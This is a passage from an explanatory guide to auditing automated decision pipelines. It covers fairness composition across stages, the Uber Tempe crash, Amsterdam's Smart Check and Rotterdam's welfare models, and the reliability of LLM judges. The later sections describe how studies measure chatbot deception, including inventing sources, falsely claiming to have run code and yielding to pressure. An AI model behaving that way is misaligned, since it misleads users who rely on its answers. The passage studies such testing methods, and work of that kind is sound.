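Complaints make this more likely, because applicants have reason to report errors that cost them money and little reason to mention the others. A clerk who reopens a file over a missing letter should therefore check all three variables before rerunning the decision. Checking every variable is impractical with 50 concepts, but a reviewer can at least correct related ones together, such as all the attributes that describe the wing.

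Before the office lets reviewers correct a few values at a time, the auditor should test this practice on cases where the right decision is known. The auditor should correct the values in the order reviewers do and count how many right decisions turn wrong after one correction, after two, and so on. If many do, the office should treat a changed result as a reason for a full review, not as the new decision.

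The reviewer can also be wrong. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a driverless Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. An auditor should therefore check the values that people enter as strictly as those the machine produces.

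### The last six seconds in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software recorded a class (vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or other) and a predicted path for each object it detected. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash using these intermediate variables.

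| Seconds before impact | Recorded class | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none; not in the car's way | none |
| 5.2 | other | standing still | none |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still | none |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane | none |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between standing still and the next lane | none |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still | none |
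| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane | none |
| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane | plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | detects an emergency; holds back braking |
| 0.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | sounds an alarm; plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | | | operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

The software never classified the woman walking across the road as a pedestrian, but that error alone doesn't explain the crash. Each time an object's class changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it kept treating her as an object with no history of movement. The designers had also not included crossing outside a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals. Even so, if the software had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, it might have predicted her path from her speed and direction.

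By 1.2 seconds before impact, the variables were accurate enough to show the danger. The class was still wrong, but the predicted path lay in front of the car. The remaining failure was in the rule, which delayed braking for one second after the system detected an emergency because Uber worried about false alarms. It then allowed hard braking only if that could prevent the collision, not if it would only soften the impact.

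A correction experiment would put "pedestrian" in every row and rerun the rest of the old software. The simulations in the report changed more than the classification. Uber reran the scene with its September 2018 software, which classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted her path and braked in time. Because both the classification and the path prediction had improved, the result doesn't show how much each contributed. Volvo simulated the car's factory-fitted emergency brake, which Uber had switched off during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. In these simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, the brake prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

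The NTSB placed the probable cause outside the software. The operator, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was streaming a video on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one. A camera in the car faced the operator, but investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed her recordings before the crash. The NTSB also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs as contributing factors. Investigators established these facts from cabin video, phone records, blood tests, company documents and interviews, none of which were in the log of classes and paths.

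## Checking the whole pipeline and its outcomes

Suppose the grant office adds a completeness check, a program that rejects applications with missing documents before the reading stage. An auditor follows the applicants who really qualify for a grant. The completeness check passes 90% of them in the north of the city and 80% in the south. Of those who pass, the rest of the pipeline approves 90% in the north and 80% in the south.

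| Qualifying applicants | North | South | South ÷ north |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the completeness check | 90% | 80% | 0.89 |
| Get approval, among those who passed the check | 90% | 80% | 0.89 |
| Get approval, among all who qualify | 81% | 64% | 0.79 |

A common benchmark for such ratios is four fifths, which comes from US hiring guidelines. Agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Here each stage meets the benchmark, but the pipeline as a whole does not. An auditor who tests each tool separately, as auditors do under New York City's Local Law 144, would report a ratio of 0.89 for each and miss the pipeline's failure to meet the benchmark.

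The more stages a pipeline has, the closer to equal each stage must be for the overall ratio to reach 0.80. If every stage has the same ratio, that ratio must be 0.894 with two stages, 0.928 with three and 0.956 with five. The benchmark is also crude. Raising the south's rate at either stage from 80% to 81% would bring the pipeline to exactly 0.80 but help very few people, so the auditor should report the rates as well as the verdict.

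The benchmark's legal future is in doubt. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department objects to liability for unequal effects alone. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has sent the White House, for review, its plan to withdraw the guidelines. The National Law Review reports that the agency projected a final rule in November 2026, which would take effect in January 2027 and would not change other agencies' use of the guidelines. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, former EEOC chair Burrows (2026) defends disparate impact law as one of the few existing ways to hold employers accountable for automated screening.

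The Justice Department also wants plaintiffs to prove that the practice they challenge, rather than some other one, caused the disparity. Job applicants who faced two screens like those in the table would then need records from both.

### When the ratios multiply

*Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) gives the conditions under which an auditor can multiply the ratios. Everyone who reaches the final result must have passed the earlier stage, and the later ratio must cover only people who passed it. The auditor must also judge the earlier stage by the final standard. For the completeness check, that means measuring how many people who qualify for a grant get through, not how accurately the program spots missing documents.

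That last condition is easy to break when different organisations run the stages. The completeness check could judge every document correctly and still reject more qualifying tenants in the south, perhaps because landlords there seldom provide written leases. Bower and colleagues give the example of a candidate who would do a job well but never had guidance on writing a CV.

Each stage's pass rate also has to be measured on the applicants who actually reach that stage. Suppose the supplier of each stage had instead tested it on all qualifying applicants and found that 80% of the southern ones passed. Then 80% of southern applicants would get through both stages if the stages rejected the same people, but only 60% would if they rejected entirely different people. The auditor can't tell which is true from the suppliers' figures, and so has to follow individual cases from beginning to end.

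A later stage can sometimes make up for an earlier one. In an example by Bower and colleagues, 100 equally qualified people, ten of them from a minority, compete for 20 interviews and two jobs. Without any preference, minority applicants get an average of 0.2 jobs. Tripling their chances at either the interview stage or the hiring stage raises that to 0.5. But if only one or two of them get an interview, even hiring them all may not make up for the earlier stage.

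### Fair parts and unfair wholes

Multiplication covers the simplest case, in which each person passes through the stages independently of everyone else. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, study other ways of combining decisions. They mostly use individual fairness, which requires people who are similar for the purpose at hand to have similar chances:

|p_u − p_v| ≤ D(u, v)

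Here p_u and p_v are the chances of people u and v, and D(u, v) measures, from 0 to 1, how much the two people differ in relevant ways.

If two students differ by 0.1, a college that admits one with a probability of 10% and the other with 20% is just within the limit. If both apply to two such colleges, their chances of at least one place are 19% and 36%. That gap of 17 points exceeds the limit, even though each college is within it. If each college's chances were 50% and 60%, the gap would be only nine points. Dwork and Ilvento prove that adding another fair college keeps the system within the limit if everyone already has at least an even chance of a place and the new college also gives everyone at least an even chance.

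Competition between tasks causes a different problem. Suppose a website has room for one advertisement, and an advertiser of household goods outbids an employer whenever both want the same person. The employer bids on two equally qualified people half the time each. The household advertiser bids on one of them 80% of the time, because she has just had a baby, and on the other 20% of the time. She sees the job advertisement with a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%, and the other person with 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. Each advertiser can be fair by the standards of its own task even though the combined result is unfair. Dwork and Ilvento prove that this can happen for any two tasks with non-trivial standards of similarity, whatever rule settles ties. Their simplest remedy is to pick one advertiser at random and let only that one decide whether to bid, which restores fairness but fills fewer slots.

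Comparing group averages can miss this. If the employer notices that too few women see the advertisement and bids more for women in general, it will mostly reach women without small children, because the household advertiser still outbids it for mothers. Men and women then see the advertisement at equal average rates, while mothers remain excluded. The employer may have no data on who is a parent, and collecting it may be illegal.

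Dwork and Ilvento also show that components that look unfair can form a fair system. They conclude that auditors can't safely judge a whole system fair or unfair from tests of its single components.

Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, found that the damage to fairness has no upper limit when a later stage compares people with whoever else got through. For example, a company might hire similar candidates at equal rates and later promote the best performer in each team. If it nearly always puts minority candidates in a team with someone more qualified, they will seldom get promoted, even though both stages follow these rules. This can also happen by accident, such as when a company gives every minority recruit an experienced mentor in the same team.

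Testing the pipeline as a whole would catch much of this, but Dwork and colleagues consider it insufficient because it gives the designers of each stage little guidance and the company would have to repeat it whenever it changed its promotion policy. They instead design the hiring stage to stay fair under a family of later policies, by giving similar people similar chances of joining each kind of team.

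A test of final results can also hide disparities among those who get through earlier stages. Suppose two similar candidates, Alice and Bob, each have a 10% chance of a job offer. With an offer, Alice would have a 90% chance of promotion and Bob a 10% chance. Measured from the application stage, their chances of promotion are 9% and 1%, a gap of only eight points. Measured from the offer stage, the gap is 80 points. An auditor should therefore report both gaps.

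People also pass through the systems of several organisations. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that small disadvantages can add up when independent systems all treat the same people slightly worse, and that researchers understand this problem much less well than its counterpart in privacy. The grant office's auditor can't measure what a bank or a landlord's screening software does to the same tenants, and should list those effects as outside the audit's scope.

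### The fallacy of the broken part

When outcomes look wrong, the natural next step is to find the stage responsible. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) recommends that developers trace unfairness to the design choice that caused it instead of treating its symptoms.

In their 2021 paper on ethics-based auditing, Mökander and colleagues warn against what Lauer calls the "fallacy of the broken part", the instinct to look for a faulty component and repair it. They argue that most serious failures of automated decision systems come from wrong requirements, not coding errors. In such cases every part works as its designers intended, but they intended the wrong thing. The paper cites a 2011 work on safety engineering for this claim, which is older than most of the systems it is applied to, so "most" is uncertain. Whatever the exact share, an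 audit has to examine a system's actual effects and the goals of the people involved, as well as the code.

Stage evidence can also locate a wrong requirement once outcomes show that something is wrong. It exposed three faults that were not coding errors: the grant office's missing variable for carers, the health score trained to predict cost, and the one-second delay before Uber's car could brake.

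But each discovery needed a standard from outside the pipeline, such as a count of illnesses, and someone had to think to apply it. The reply also assumes that one stage contributes more to the problem than the others. In the north and south example, the records show only that both stages contribute equally. Which one to change depends on the cost of each repair and on who would benefit.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

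Amsterdam is a harder test because the city used a readable model and checked its outcomes before relying on it. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the case, which Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw investigated together.

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would choose which applications to investigate. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year.

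The model was an explainable boosting machine, which shows how each variable contributes to the score. It used 15 variables, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out sex, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. Applications scoring above 0.56 went to investigators. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on the system in the Algorithm Register, one employee then checked whether the case deserved investigation, another investigated it, and a third made the decision.

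The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, which describes the technical audit, notes two weaknesses in this data. More than half of the training cases had the label "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

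The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of the group that it flagged wrongly | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share flagged, among people whose applications were in order | 25.86% | 43.88% |
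| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse by the last, since a flag against a Dutch applicant was more often mistaken. The figures imply that, according to the labels, about 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones deserved investigation. Because these rates differ, an imperfect model cannot treat the two groups equally by every measure. It can still come closer to equality on two measures at once, so Lighthouse Reports is wrong to say that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another.

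The city chose the measure in the second row to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants fared about 30% worse than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as badly as those with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that the caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

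To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western nationality. Among applications that had been in order, it did the reverse. This weakened the link between suspicion and any variable that stood in for nationality. The gap by nationality almost disappeared, but the model became less fair to full-time parents, and the city did not try to correct the model's bias against men.

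### The pilot and the decision to stop

In 2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding applications that deserved investigation. It was also biased again, this time in the opposite direction.

| Who decided | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | women |
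| Original model | non-Dutch | men |
| Reweighted model, earlier applications | almost equal | men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | women |

Women in the pilot were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Neither published account gives a margin of error, and chance may explain part of the gap. For example, if the model had wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six. Still, the city couldn't show that the model was fair. Its project manager wanted another 12 months of testing, but in late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, who was in charge of social affairs, told the council, "I have decided to stop the pilot." The city estimates that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

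Because the model was readable, a council of benefit recipients and advocates could object to particular variables, and the city removed several, including age. The journalists could also enter an invented applicant and see how the model scored them. But none of the 15 variables mentioned sex or nationality, so reading the model would not have revealed the bias, which showed up only in the outcomes.

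Evidence from the individual stages then located only part of the problem. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the threshold of 0.56 was too low, which makes sense for a model trained mostly on suspicious cases. The city could easily have raised it. Lighthouse Reports found no similar explanation for the reversed bias. The applicants may have changed, or the reweighting may have gone too far. Employees also decided which flags were wrong, so their judgement may have changed rather than the model's behaviour.

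To separate these causes, an auditor would need the variables, scores and findings for each application. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing them, so the journalists sent their tests to the city and received only totals for each group. The city also could not reproduce its original split of the data into training and test cases. An auditor therefore needs case-level records as well as a readable model to locate a fault in the model's outcomes.

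Claims about a system need an expiry date. The latest version of the city's register entry, from September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use but still includes the claim that it selects cases better than a staff member and treats groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics.

### Whether the aim was wrong

Some critics opposed the experiment regardless of these repairs. In March 2022, the council of benefit recipients asked the city to abandon it, arguing that checking everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. An auditor can test part of that argument by comparing the number of people investigated with the number of errors found. But the 3% counts only fraud, and the model was also meant to detect honest mistakes, so it understates what an investigation might find.

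Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city informally, called the project "fundamentally a bad idea". He doubted that a government has the right to use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. He also warned that reweighting by nationality could leave smaller groups, such as migrant women, worse off without anyone noticing. An auditor can't settle the first objection by measurement, but can examine the second if the groups are large enough.

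The city's former data scientist Loek Berkers replied that stopping was also a choice, because it returned applicants to caseworkers whose decisions the city's own analysis had found biased. It's a fair point that ending the pilot didn't end the problem, but it doesn't answer de Zwart, who would presumably object to an unbiased version too. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts says that fairness methods leave the deeper causes of discrimination in place and that preventing fraud might be a better goal than detecting it. She finds it difficult to say whether governments should stop using these algorithms altogether.

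The fallacy of the broken part applies here because even a complete set of case records would have shown only how well Smart Check chose people to investigate, not whether the city should have chosen them that way.

### What the variables revealed in Rotterdam

The variables in Rotterdam's welfare fraud system were themselves cause for alarm. *rotterdam risk score* describes how the city used the system from 2017 to 2021 to rank welfare recipients by their supposed risk of fraud and investigate those with the highest scores. Lighthouse Reports spent two years seeking the training data, model file and code, and found variables on people's mental health history, relationships and languages. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, also by Lighthouse Reports, lists clothing and fluency in Dutch as further variables, and reports that the system targeted single mothers with migrant backgrounds.

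A reader can question, without using statistics, whether someone's clothes are relevant to their right to benefits. Journalists who had the model and data could also test how such variables affected the scores, and they found apparent discrimination by gender and language skill. Rotterdam told them that it had never tested whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Access to the variables exposed a bad choice in Rotterdam. Amsterdam chose its variables more carefully, but a bias remained that only the outcomes revealed.

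### Outcome checks for every audit

The auditor should calculate selection and error rates for the whole pipeline, from application to final letter, and then for each stage among the people who reached it. Wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals should be counted separately because they harm different people. Where there is enough data, the auditor should also check combinations of characteristics, such as sex and parenthood, because the job advertisement in Dwork and Ilvento's example could reach women and men equally and still miss mothers.

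These rates need to be measured regularly. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) criticises tests that treat the world as fixed, because the people a system deals with change, sometimes as a result of its own decisions. If the completeness check discourages southern tenants from applying again, next year's figures may look better simply because fewer of them apply. The grant office could recalculate the rates each month and call the auditor back when a gap exceeds a limit the two have agreed in advance.

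Auditors need to count human overrides separately, by direction and by group. If clerks overturn 10% of wrongful refusals in the north but only 4% in the south, they are adding a disparity that no test of the software alone would reveal. A low override rate may mean that the system is accurate or that clerks approve whatever it produces. Comparing the rate with reviewers' findings helps distinguish the two. If reviewers find that 8% of refusals are wrong and clerks reverse only 1% of refusals, the clerks are failing to correct most of the errors.

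Appeals are useful, but the people who appeal are not a random sample of those refused. Suppose 40 of 1,000 refused applicants appeal and 30 succeed. That 75% success rate can't be assumed to hold for the other 960. If reviewers check a random sample of those 960 and find that 5% should have received a grant, then about 48 people were wrongly refused and never appealed, which is more than the 30 who won. The auditor should find out whether the people who were wrongly refused but didn't appeal understood the refusal letter and knew they could appeal.

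People who never applied are the hardest to count. De Zwart asked why Amsterdam didn't build an algorithm to find residents who are entitled to welfare but don't claim it. The grant office has no files on such people, so the auditor must estimate their number from a household survey or, if the law allows, from tax and rent records. Suppose 1,000 households in each part of the city qualify for a grant, and 600 apply in the north but only 450 in the south.

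| Qualifying households | North | South | South ÷ north |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Apply | 600 | 450 | 0.75 |
| Pass the completeness check | 540 | 360 | 0.67 |
| Receive a grant | 486 | 288 | 0.59 |

The ratio is still 0.79 among applicants, but it is 0.59 among all households that qualify. The largest loss occurs before the software receives a file. Better software can't recover that loss, but a shorter form or a letter to tenants in arrears might.

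## Auditing a metric built from rubric scores

Suppose the grant office puts a chatbot on its website to answer applicants' questions, and the supplier reports that 82% of test conversations complied with its honesty policy. That figure also comes from a decision pipeline. The supplier defined honesty, wrote a rubric (a list of criteria to score separately) and invented test cases. A judge model (a language model that scores other systems' output) then scored each conversation on each criterion, and a formula turned those scores into the 82% figure.

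The judge model is the reading stage, the criterion scores are the intermediate variables, and the formula is the decision stage. An auditor can therefore ask, as usual, whether the scores are accurate, whether the total depends only on them, and whether the formula makes sense.

The reference values are less certain, though. A bank statement can settle whether a tenant owes a month's rent, but reviewers have to judge whether an answer left a misleading impression, and two careful reviewers can disagree even after reading every word. As with the grant files, the auditor should report how often reviewers disagree. If they still disagree after discussing a conversation, it has no reference value, and the auditor should count it separately instead of forcing an answer.

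### Microsoft's test of deception

In *ASSERT*, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline of this kind at Microsoft to measure deception in conversation, then varied one part at a time to see how much the result changed. Because a transcript doesn't reveal intent, they defined deception as a statement or omission that contradicts the scenario's reference material, or goes beyond what it supports, and that could change what a user believes or decides.

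Their rubric has ten criteria. Six describe behaviour that should never appear, such as inventing a source or claiming to have run code. The other four describe behaviour that should appear when the situation calls for it, such as admitting uncertainty. The judge first decides which criteria apply to a conversation and then whether the system met each of them. If cᵢⱼ is 1 when conversation i meets criterion j and 0 when it doesn't, and Aᵢ is the set of criteria that apply, the compliance rate over n conversations is

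R = (1/n) · Σᵢ min{cᵢⱼ : j in Aᵢ}

so a single failed criterion makes the whole conversation non-compliant.

The test cases combined the six forbidden behaviours with four situations, in which the user relies on the answer, states something false, challenges a contradiction or asks for an official account. Each combination had five scenarios, for a total of 120. Grok-4.3, a model from xAI, played the user for up to six turns. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was both the system under test and the judge. The compliance rate was 82%.

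| What changed | Compliance rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing: the judge scored the same conversations five more times | 81% to 83% |
| Nothing: three new sets of conversations from the same scenarios | 82% to 87% |
| GPT-5.5 played the user | above 90% |
| Another model was the judge | 80% (Opus-4.7), 95% (Grok-4.3) |
| The judge needed less or more evidence to fail a criterion | about 80% to above 90% |

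The first two rows show how much the rate varies by chance when nobody changes anything. The larger shifts come from choices that a supplier could defend and might never mention. A confidence interval accounts for sampling variation but not for these choices, such as which judge to use. For 98 compliant conversations out of 120, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 74% to 88%.

A multiverse analysis reruns an analysis under many reasonable sets of choices. It is especially useful for comparisons, as Fogliato and colleagues found when they tested three systems with three judges.

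| Judge | Rate for GPT-5.5 | Rate for Opus-4.7 | Rate for Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 64% | 50% |
| Opus-4.7 | 80% | 97% | 67% |
| Grok-4.3 | 95% | 99% | 97% |

GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus-4.7 each came first when it was the judge. With Grok-4.3 as judge, only four points separate first from last, or about five conversations. A buyer who saw only one judge's scores would not know that another judge reverses the order. Fogliato and colleagues advise against treating a gap between systems as decisive if a reasonable change in the method produces a larger shift.

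Some measurements are more robust than this. When the team measured how often systems infer sensitive facts about users, no change they tried moved the rate by more than about six points. For responses to people in crisis, results under worst-case prompting differed from those under a natural mixture by more than 30 points, so the choice of test cases mattered most there.

### Two points apart and 26 disagreements

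GPT-5.5 and Opus-4.7 gave the GPT-5.5 system almost the same rate, 82% and 80%. They nevertheless disagreed about 26 of the 120 conversations. The published figures imply this breakdown:

| | Opus-4.7: complies | Opus-4.7: fails |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5: complies | 84 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5: fails | 12 | 10 |

The totals nearly match because the 14 disagreements in one direction offset most of the effect of the 12 in the other, so an auditor who compared only the totals would conclude that the judges were interchangeable. But of the 36 conversations that at least one judge failed, both failed only ten. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.30, far below the 0.86 in the earlier example of two reviewers looking for rent arrears. Opus-4.7 was more likely to fail the system for mild concessions to a persistent user, and GPT-5.5 for literal factual slips.

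The judges disagreed whether or not they used the ten criteria. When they gave a single verdict on each conversation instead, both reported 84% but still disagreed about 20 conversations.

The weakest criterion also depended more on the judge than on the system, which would be a problem for someone trying to repair the chatbot. All three systems did worst on false statements when GPT-5.5 was the judge, and on giving way to pressure over several turns when Grok-4.3 was. The judges mostly differed about whether a conversation failed. Of 360 conversations, GPT-5.5 marked 125 as failures, Opus-4.7 marked 68 and Grok-4.3 marked 11. When GPT-5.5 and Opus-4.7 both failed a conversation, they named largely the same criteria.

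### Comparing the criterion scores with people's

Comparing judge models can't show which judge is right, so the auditor needs people to label some of the conversations. Reviewers could read all 36 conversations that either judge failed, starting with the disagreements, and a random 42 of the 84 that both passed. Each of those 42 counts twice in the estimate, so if the reviewers find three failures among them, the judges probably missed about six.

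Failures on any one criterion may be too rare for the auditor to estimate how often the judge misses them. For example, only two of the 120 conversations might contain an invented source. The auditor can solve this by planting invented sources in 30 more conversations and counting how many the judge finds.

The judge has to be very accurate on each criterion, because errors add up. If it wrongly fails each criterion with probability α, and k criteria apply, it wrongly fails the conversation with probability

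1 − (1 − α)ᵏ

provided the errors are independent. With α = 2% and all ten criteria in play, this is 18%. A perfectly honest chatbot would then score 82%, the same as the baseline in Microsoft's study. Real errors probably aren't independent, and seldom do all the criteria apply, so this doesn't explain the baseline. It does show why a longer rubric can lower the score without any change in the chatbot.

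Some researchers use other models to supply the reference values. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took the majority verdict of three larger models as the correct answer. This is cheap, but any mistake that two of the three models share counts as correct. By that standard, judges were less accurate in seven of eight settings when they scored all the criteria in one request instead of one at a time. The smaller of the two judges also became more likely to mark criteria as met, especially those early or in the middle of the list. The auditor should therefore ask whether the supplier sent the criteria to the judge together or one at a time.

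Official answer keys also need checking. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight benchmarks of language models' cybersecurity knowledge. They selected 1,140 questions where most models disagreed with the key, and an automated checker with access to search examined 998 of them. It found that the key was wrong in 238 cases and right in 653. Models' disagreement with the key is thus useful for choosing questions to review, but changing the key to match the majority would have spoiled far more answers than it corrected.

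### Does the judge follow the words or the numbers?

Many rubrics use scores from 1 to 5, with a description of each level. The numbers are only labels for the descriptions, so reversing them should not change which description the judge chooses. If 1 now means "excellent", a judge that used to give an excellent summary a 5 should give it a 1. The auditor converts the reversed score s back with 6 − s and compares the result with the original score.

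Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, ran this test on seven judge models and five benchmarks. Judges can also give different scores when nothing changes, so the team ran the original rubric twice and calculated

Δ = A_repeat − A_reversed

where A_repeat is the share of identical scores in the two ordinary runs and A_reversed is the share that stays the same after reversal and conversion. Δ was positive in 34 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and exceeded the team's threshold of two percentage points in 30.

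Correcting for repeat runs changes how the models compare. On one set of summaries, Gemma-4-31B repeated 97.7% of its own scores when nothing changed and kept 80.8% after reversing the numbers, a drop of about 17 points. GPT-5.4 went from 86.2% to 81.9%, a drop of about four points. Without the correction, the two models would look equally robust.

The reversal mostly did less damage to criteria that a judge can check against a text. For six of the seven judges, it did the least damage to consistency, which asks whether the source supports a summary's claims, and the most to coherence or relevance. GPT-5.4 was the exception. On another benchmark, safety scores were among the most affected even though the criteria were fairly explicit. Kim and colleagues therefore treat checkability as a hypothesis about the cause.

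Averaging the original and converted scores is a partial remedy. It improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 comparisons, usually only slightly. For Gemma on the summaries, the rank correlation rose from 0.394 to 0.408. The remedy doubles the cost. The auditor should also keep both scores, because an average of 3 could come from two 3s or from a 1 and a 5.

The team didn't test yes/no criteria like Microsoft's. An auditor could adapt the method by asking the judge both "Does the answer contain an invented source?" and "Is every source in the answer real?", and counting how often the two replies conflict. As with the scale, the auditor first needs to know how often the judge's reply changes when the same question is repeated.

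### Reasons and quotations

Judge models often write a short critique with each verdict. If a judge writes that the chatbot invented a source but gives the verdict "compliant", either the critique or the verdict is wrong. Zhang and colleagues used a separate model to check whether each critique supported its verdict. In seven of eight settings, judges that gave the verdict first were more consistent than those that wrote the critique first.

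That result could also arise because a judge that has already given a verdict can write a critique to fit it, so the two agree even if the verdict is wrong. In the same study, the verdict-first format also gave the most accurate verdicts in five of eight settings, so putting the verdict first isn't necessarily a bad choice. But a consistency check can only find contradictions in the record, not show why the judge reached its verdict. The auditor can make the check more demanding by showing reviewers the critique without the verdict and asking them which verdict it supports.

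A critique may also rest on a sentence that the chatbot never wrote. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes RULERS, a system that can catch this. A language model first turns a rubric into a fixed checklist, typically with 20 items, and the system stores a hash of it so that the criteria can't change between cases. The judge gives each item 0, 1 or 2 points, quotes evidence and gives the number of its source sentence. A program then checks that the quotation appears in that sentence.

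Some criteria can't be judged from a single quoted sentence. RULERS asks for a passage when judging how an argument develops, and for a general statement with supporting passages when judging tone. If no quotation could justify the score, it lowers the score's confidence or refers the case to a person. Microsoft's criterion about misleading omissions is hard to check with quotations from the conversation, because the evidence is what the conversation leaves out. The judge could quote the missing condition from the reference material, and the program could confirm that the quotation appears there and not in the conversation. A person would still have to check the conversation for paraphrases.

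In its last step, RULERS uses 200 examples with human scores to adjust for judges that are too strict or too lenient. Hong and colleagues measured agreement with people using a version of kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones. On 7,421 student essays, GPT-4o-mini reached a kappa of 0.71 with RULERS and 0.46 when it just read the rubric and gave a number. The same statistical adjustment raised the simple method only to 0.54, so most of the gain came from the other steps. On summaries, a simpler checklist method did better than RULERS with both Llama models tested.

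Checking quotations contributed little to this agreement. Without the evidence step, the essay result fell from 0.71 to 0.68, well within the margin of error. The program can only confirm that the quoted sentence exists, but the step is still worth having in an audit because it lets a reviewer go straight to that sentence and decide whether it supports the score.

### Does the total follow the stated rule?

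Rubrics often include rules for combining scores. For example, the grant office might average accuracy and completeness but cap the score at 2 out of 5 if the chatbot reveals another applicant's data. An answer that gets 5 for accuracy and 4 for completeness but leaks another applicant's address should get 2, not 4.5. If the judge model combines the scores itself while writing its reply, it may omit the cap, and nobody can tell from the final score.

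In *Graph-Structured Rubrics*, Chen, Mu and colleagues (2026) move the rule for combining scores out of the model. Before seeing any answers, a language model translates the rubric into a small program. The judge then scores the individual criteria, and the program combines the scores in a fixed order and logs every step. An auditor can replay this calculation, as with the grant table.

To measure how much the combining rule matters, they applied these programs and a plain weighted average to the same criterion scores. The programs exactly matched the reference scores more often than the weighted average did on all four datasets, by 0.36 to 5.79 percentage points, with the largest gain being from 44.3% to 50.1%. The weighted average did better on some other measures. For example, its total was more often within one point of the reference on two datasets.

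The automatic check confirms only that each program can run, so someone has to read the program to confirm that it means the same as the rubric. If the translation turned "no more than 2" into "subtract 2", the program would pass the check and give the leaking answer a score of 2.5. In the experiments, the system wrote a new program for each case, which would leave an auditor with thousands to read. The grant office should therefore use one fixed program for its chatbot.

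### Faults outside the judge

Errors in other stages can be far larger than a judge's mistakes. Berriche and colleagues tested ten models on 48,662 questions and found 15 kinds of fault across eight cybersecurity benchmarks.

| Stage | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | In four benchmarks, more than 95% of the questions test knowledge rather than analysis | The score says little about analysis |
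| Prompt | Four models misread a placeholder in the answer template | Up to 90.9 points below similar models |
| Generation | The software stops at the first line break, while Qwen3.6 is still reasoning | 85.9 points lost |
| Generation | The length limit is below the provider's minimum, so every request to GPT-5.4 fails | 0.3% instead of 81.4% |
| Reading the answer | One rule needs an exact match, another only the right beginning | 0.3% or 80.0% for the same answers |
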